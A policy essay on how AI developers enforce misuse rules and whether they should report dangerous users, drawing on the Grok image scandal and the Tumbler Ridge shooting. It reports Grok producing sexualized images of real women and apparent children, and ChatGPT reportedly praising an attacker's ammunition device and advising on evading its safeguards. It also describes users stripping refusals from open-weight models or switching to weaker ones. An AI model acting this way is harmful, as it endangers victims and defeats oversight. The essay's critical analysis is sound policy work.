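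Delaying a product normally costs money, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But he also argues that responsible practices help it recruit, and that rivals copy them once they start losing candidates. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the essay appeared (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially because the essay also announced other things, including a delay in training the next model. Still, it suggests that caution can be profitable while a developer is ahead of its rivals and customers have few better alternatives, though the choice would be harder for a developer that was losing customers.

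### Grok's undressed photographs

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built looser limits into its chatbot Grok, which had a "spicy" setting for generating images and videos. Grok was also part of the social network X, where it replied to users in public. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress women in photographs that others had posted, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

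On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify but kept the feature available to the customers who brought in revenue. By then the press was covering the story worldwide. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and on January 12 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. Two days later X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on January 16, and the European Commission opened an investigation on January 26.

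The company can't have had trouble detecting the misuse, since Grok was posting the images in public. It changed course only under pressure, much as Apple did over children's purchases. Every part of Bendix and MacKay's alarm was present, from the victims' complaints to the threat of government action. Someone who privately uses a model to plan a cyberattack sets off no such alarm, so public pressure is likely to work best against the most visible misuse.

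### What the law requires

Most new laws for AI developers address rarer and larger harms than Grok's. The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists suitable safeguards, such as filtering requests and answers, training models to refuse, and giving access only to vetted users. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

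xAI signed the code's chapter on safety months before the Grok scandal. That chapter concentrates on dangers like biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so a developer could take it seriously and still do little about undressed photographs. The Commission investigated X under the Digital Services Act instead.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million. New York's similar RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both laws let the developer write the plan it must follow, so a developer that promises little can comply easily. California's law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures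 more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, so cheating 25,000 people on dating apps would fall far short of the threshold.

These penalties look small compared with the revenue at stake. If violators bring in 5% to 7% of a developer's revenue, even the EU's maximum fine of 3% would cancel out only about half of that. The comparison overstates the violators' value to the developer, since revenue isn't profit and most of them probably broke only the company's own rules. But a developer that cared only about fines would have little reason to search hard for violators who pay their bills.

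The other legal pressures are no stronger. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Officials can use that time to test a model, but they can't learn from it how the developer will treat its customers after release. Under the Cox ruling, a developer is unlikely to be liable for its users' copyright infringement unless it encouraged the infringement or designed its model for it.

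The EU also requires developers to publish some information. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers certain features of its chatbot and describes a system that combines automatic detection with user reports. User reports are much less useful for a chatbot than for a social network, because other people see what an offender posts on a social network, but normally only the offender sees a chatbot conversation.

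### Customers whose data nobody keeps

Some business customers buy access with zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. The developer's filters can still block a request as it arrives, but an investigator who becomes suspicious a week later can't read the earlier conversations. Fraud like that of the dating apps, which shows up only as a pattern across thousands of conversations, would be very hard to find.

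One of Anthropic's biology cases shows how hard it is to police misuse. In May 2026, its filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform's traffic went through a service with zero data retention, but its builders had also used ordinary accounts, and Anthropic seems to have learned much of what it knows from those. It banned all the accounts it could link to the platform, but the operator was back within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no data.

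Zero data retention also suits a developer that would rather not know about misuse, since a firm without records is safer when liability depends on what it knew. Banks don't have this option, because the law makes them keep records on their customers. A developer that insisted on keeping data would lose some honest customers to rivals that didn't, so no company is likely to keep much more data than its rivals.

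Anthropic proposes treating sensitive work differently. It argues that safe access to advanced biology requires the developer to retain some data and the user to provide some evidence of who they are. A hospital could then use a model to summarize patients' notes with no records kept, but the developer would keep some records if the hospital wanted help redesigning a virus. The developer would still need a filter to tell the two kinds of request apart.

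### Can a banned user go elsewhere?

AI developers mostly don't meet Kraakman's third condition, because a banned user can often turn to another firm. After Anthropic's filter blocked the virus research, the platform's operator arranged to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different models for different parts of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence campaign that returned after earlier enforcement and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

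Open-weight models are an even simpler alternative. Their developers publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with enough computing power can use one privately, where nobody can ban them. A skilled user can also remove the model's tendency to refuse requests.

A ban can still do some good if it leaves the user with a worse model. A researcher working on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined the work to two of the company's weakest. Anthropic judges that these gave limited help, mostly with planning and data analysis. The Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and a rival's best model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

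Enforcement therefore prevents roughly the extra harm a user could do with the blocked model compared with the best one they can still get. For a romance scam, that is close to zero, since plenty of models can write a convincing love letter. For the most advanced hacking or biology, it may be large, but it shrinks as open-weight models improve, and distillation speeds that up. In both of Anthropic's examples, the laxer alternatives included an older Anthropic model. A developer could prevent this by protecting its old models better or withdrawing them.

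Some offenders use another person's account instead of switching to another model. One political hacker attacked European parties and media for a month using access credentials stolen from Anthropic's customers. Checking customers' identities wouldn't have helped, because the account holders were real and honest. Blocking stolen credentials stops the hacker for a while, but also cuts off the customer until someone works out what happened.

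### What outside evaluators can see

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to working with embedded outside evaluators who have access like an employee's. He admitted that in the company's own risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

CyberScoop names three organizations as embedded evaluators at Anthropic: METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models; the biosecurity group SecureBio; and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic brought them in voluntarily, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include embedded evaluators. Until it does, the evaluators presumably depend on Anthropic's continued consent.

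METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research, have also tested OpenAI's models.

None of this work appears to cover misuse enforcement directly. These groups mostly study what models can do and whether developers can control them. SecureBio might well test whether a filter stops dangerous biology requests, and the public would then learn something about one part of the system. Neither company seems to have asked anyone to check its bans, its appeals or how it treats high-paying customers.

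Such a check could be small. Suppose evaluators re-examined 400 randomly chosen bans and found that eight were wrong. The error rate would then be about 2%, with a plausible range of 1% to 4%. Two percent of the 11.4 million bans of early 2026 would be 228,000 accounts, more than five times as many as Anthropic restored. If the evaluators sorted the bans by reason, they could also estimate how many involved real danger and how many involved only a forbidden country.

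Evaluators would need to use test customers, as bank regulators do, to measure how much misuse developers miss. Some should pose as offenders who spread their work over weeks. Others should pose as security consultants and vaccine researchers, to measure how often the filters block honest work. The developer would have to authorize the tests but shouldn't know which accounts were involved, or its staff might give them special attention.

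## Should AI developers have to report dangerous users to the authorities?

Banning a dangerous user protects the developer's service, but the user may be just as dangerous afterwards. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a Canadian teenager and didn't tell the police. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

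### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI's systems detected the account while scanning for misuse, including possible violence, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported. About a dozen employees then reviewed it. Some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson.

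According to OpenAI, it referred users to the police at the time only if they posed an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect*, 2026). The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who correctly judged in June that the user would eventually hurt somebody might not have called the risk imminent.

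After the attack, OpenAI gave the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) what it knew. It also discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed.

On February 26 O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company no longer required a user to mention a target, a method and a time before it would consider a referral. Mental health experts now helped to assess hard cases, and OpenAI would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June under the new criteria.

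She added that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts several months earlier, so some of the changes may have been in place before the attack. If OpenAI had reviewed its old bans under the new criteria, it might have told the police about this user in time. But the police might still not have been able to stop her. The RCMP said after the attack that officers had already visited the home several times over concerns about her mental health.

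OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). With hundreds of millions of users, 200 referrals is at most about one user in a million. The figure doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous or how many dangerous people OpenAI missed. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

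Survivors, witnesses and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI for negligence. If they win because OpenAI didn't warn the police, developers will in effect have a duty to report dangerous users. But they will learn what that duty requires only after an attack, when a court decides they should have foreseen it.

### Canada's bill stops short of a duty

On June 10, 2026, the Canadian government introduced a bill that covers AI chatbots as well as social networks (Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). Parliament hadn't passed it by early December. A committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

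The bill wouldn't make developers report dangerous users. Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot must immediately interrupt a conversation if the user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. The developer must also give a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, a safety plan that describes its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police and how many times it has notified them. A developer with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so.

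British Columbia had asked for a requirement to report violent content to the police. The federal minister, Marc Miller, preferred guidelines, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September the province's attorney general asked for a change to the Criminal Code instead (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Four days later Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the fall, but it wasn't clear whether he meant the online safety bill or a new one (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

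### Reporting child sexual abuse material

The closest duty in American law concerns child sexual abuse material. An online service that learns of such material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. The largest services face fines of up to $1 million for repeatedly and knowingly failing to report. But under the statute, services don't have to monitor their users or search for the material.

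The duty applies only to what a service knows about, so services can avoid much of it by not looking. In 2023 Facebook sent about 17.8 million reports and Apple sent 267. People use the two companies' products differently, but Apple also scans far less of what its customers store.

OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. That was up from about 75,000 a year earlier and fewer than 1,000 in the first half of 2024. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one image, so these figures don't show the number of offenders (OpenAI).

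The clearinghouse received 20.5 million reports from all sources in 2024, down from 36.2 million in 2023, partly because it had begun letting services combine reports about the same incident. Reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found the material in data it collected for training AI, so that year's increase is weak evidence that more people were making illegal images with AI. The clearinghouse said it couldn't act on Amazon's reports because they didn't include where the images came from.

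Amazon's reports are an extreme example of an old problem. In 2024 Grossman and colleagues at Stanford interviewed staff at platforms, the clearinghouse and police forces. They found that many reports lacked basic details and officers struggled to tell which were urgent. The statute contributes by letting the service decide most of what a report contains, so a service can meet its legal duty with a report that is useless to an investigator.

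A duty to report dangerous users would rest on much weaker evidence than a duty to report known child sexual abuse images. Those images are illegal whoever holds them, and software can recognize copies almost perfectly. Most violent conversations are legal, and a company that reports one is predicting what the user will do.

### When a private search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how the two kinds of search can be hard to tell apart. A filter run by AOL, an email provider, matched one picture in a customer's email with a known abuse image. AOL forwarded the email to the clearinghouse, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four attachments.

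A federal appeals court ruled that the clearinghouse counted as part of the government, or at least as its agent, because Congress had given it special law enforcement duties and powers. The analyst had also gone further than AOL, which hadn't opened the email or examined the other three pictures, so this was a new search, for which the government ordinarily needs a warrant. The courts later upheld Ackerman's conviction because they accepted that the analyst had acted in good faith.

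The ruling treated AOL's scan as private, and courts have generally taken the same view of other companies that scan by choice. A law that required scanning could change this. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railroads, because federal rules required some of the tests and encouraged others. If Congress made AI developers search every conversation for threats, a court might treat them as agents of the state and exclude the evidence they found. Requiring developers to report only what they find in voluntary searches would carry much less of this risk.

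Excluding evidence hinders prosecution more than prevention. An officer who has read a report can visit the user or talk to their family, even if a court later excludes the conversations from a trial.

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms also protects people from unreasonable searches, and Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists this among the rights the bill engages. A chatbot can't interrupt every user who expresses a violent intention unless software examines every conversation. Under the bill, the user receives the result as a referral to a crisis service. If Parliament added a duty to tell the police, the state would both order the search and receive the results.

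### Reporting an incident instead of a person

Some laws already require AI developers to report safety incidents, which concern the behavior or security of a model. Under California's SB 53, these include the theft of a powerful model's files and a loss of control over the model, if either results in injury. The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

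The Tumbler Ridge attack probably wouldn't have qualified. Harm that people cause with a model's help counts only if it is a catastrophe. The attack killed eight people and injured about 25, which is below California's threshold of more than 50 casualties.

The EU's AI Act is broader. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, including those that lead "directly or indirectly" to a death. The voluntary code of practice gives them ten days to report a death. If a chatbot's advice contributed to a school shooting in France, its developer might well have to report the incident. But the report would come after the shooting and go to the EU's AI regulator, which can't make arrests.

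CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes disclosures about what models did. These disclosures needn't expose any customer's conversations, and most objections to reporting users don't apply to them.

### Why voluntary reports may not be enough

The developer is often the only one who can see the danger, and the police can't ask about a person they have never heard of. Governments sent OpenAI just 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI made at least 200 referrals on its own initiative in the following quarter.

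Developers also have reasons not to report. Customers tell chatbots very private things, and a company known for calling the police may lose them to a competitor. The conversations may also embarrass the developer, which gives it a conflict of interest in deciding whether to send them to the police, whatever its staff would prefer. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device the Tumbler Ridge attacker made and advised her on getting around its safeguards. OpenAI fought to keep her conversations sealed, but on December 3 a federal judge ordered most of them released.

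Voluntary policies also differ between developers, who can change them at any time. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic reported a user's conversations to the police, and notes that the company had published no threshold for doing so. A legal duty would at least give every developer the same rule and let the public debate it.

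### What happens to innocent users

Most users flagged for violence will be harmless. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence, and a classifier flags 90% of the dangerous users and only 0.01% of the others. Even this very accurate classifier would flag about 10,000 innocent people along with 90 dangerous ones, so only about one in 112 flagged users would be dangerous.

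If the police spent five hours on each of these reports, they would need about 28 full-time officers. A large country could afford that. But five hours may not be enough to tell whether somebody will attack a school in eight months, and officers who find nothing in 111 of 112 cases may stop taking the reports seriously.

The 10,000 innocent people would include novelists, worried parents and teenagers with a dark sense of humor. A visit from armed police would frighten or endanger some of them. According to Edelson, OpenAI argued after the attack that reporting users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

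Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, expects even Bill C-34 to have this effect. In an Epoch Times article, he argues that vague duties and penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue will push developers to send doubtful cases to the police. The police would then see private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. His prediction goes beyond the text of the bill, under which developers only have to describe their referrals. The prediction would be much more convincing for a law that punished developers for each case they missed.

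People in distress may also stop asking for help if doing so could bring a police visit. A chatbot might talk someone out of a violent fantasy, or get them to accept a crisis line's number, but only if they confide in it. OpenAI has cited privacy as its reason for not referring users who threaten only themselves to the police (TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*). Treating threats to oneself differently from threats to others is sensible but hard to apply, because some attackers, including the one in Tumbler Ridge, also intend to die.

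Psychotherapy offers some evidence. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients threaten, and many states adopted similar duties. Edwards (2014) compared states over time and found that a mandatory duty to warn was associated with about 5% more homicides, perhaps because patients kept quiet or therapists avoided dangerous patients. An effect that large is hard to believe, since patients in therapy commit only a small share of homicides. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a duty to report necessarily saves lives.

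### Choosing the threshold

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) keeps the words "imminent and credible" but applies them more flexibly. A legislature could drop "imminent" and require a report when a user seems seriously likely to kill or badly injure someone, whenever that might be. This would cover a case like Tumbler Ridge but would also produce more false alarms.

The Canadian bill contains a much lower threshold. Developers must describe their criteria for notifying the police of content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of death or serious harm. This wording causes few problems in a disclosure rule, but if it triggered compulsory reports, it could cover a large share of angry conversations, because suspecting a risk requires so little evidence.

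### How reviewers change the numbers

A person who reads the whole conversation can clear most innocent users. The table continues the invented example under three policies.

| Who gets reported | Dangerous users | Innocent users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the classifier flags | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Users whom reviewers consider a serious risk | 72 | 200 | 26% |
| Users whom reviewers can't rule out | 88 | 3,000 | 2.8% |

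Moving from the second policy to the third catches 16 more dangerous users and reports 2,800 more innocent ones, or 175 innocent users for each additional dangerous one. Some people would accept that many false reports to prevent a school shooting. But a developer that faced a large fine for every missed attacker would choose the third policy whatever the public preferred, as Takáts's model of bank reports predicts.

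Reviewing all 10,090 flagged users for half an hour each would take about 5,000 hours, or a year's work for three people. That is a small expense for a company of OpenAI's size, though a real system would also flag many conversations for other reasons. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that couldn't keep up. A law that requires human review therefore needs to set a deadline, or urgent cases will wait in a queue.

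### Protecting honest mistakes

A developer that reports someone in good faith should probably not have to pay damages if the suspicion proves wrong. American law is unclear on this. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids certain online services from disclosing their users' messages, but lets them tell the government about an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. OpenAI applies a similar test when governments ask for data (OpenAI 2025). The judge in the Tumbler Ridge case found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act covers ChatGPT. If it does, a developer that reports a danger several months away may be breaking the law, because the exception is for emergencies.

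Protecting every report would go too far, because a developer would then lose nothing by reporting an innocent user, much as a web host loses nothing by deleting a lawful photograph. The law could instead protect only reports that a trained person has reviewed and explained in writing, and give the same protection to a careful decision not to report. A developer would then face penalties for failing to review a flagged user or ignoring an obvious threat, but not for a reasonable judgment that turned out badly.

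### Finding out which reports were right

Reviewers can't improve if they never learn what happened to the people they reported. The police could report back within, say, 90 days on whether each person was of no concern, needed help, or posed a real threat. They would have to leave out details of an investigation, but even these three categories would show whether a developer's reports looked more like the second row of the table or the third.

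The Canadian bill would collect only part of this. Developers would tell the Commission how many times they notified the police and in what circumstances, but nobody would have to record the outcomes. The bill would also let approved researchers use developers' data, but it would forbid developers to tell them the circumstances of police notifications. Researchers could count the notifications but couldn't check whether they were justified.

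Police feedback covers only the users a developer reported. To cover the others, a law could require a developer to file an incident report whenever it discovers that a user it flagged but didn't report went on to seriously hurt somebody. The developer would have to explain what its reviewers saw and why they didn't report the user. OpenAI gave Canadian ministers some of that explanation after Tumbler Ridge, but only because the ministers summoned the company to a meeting.
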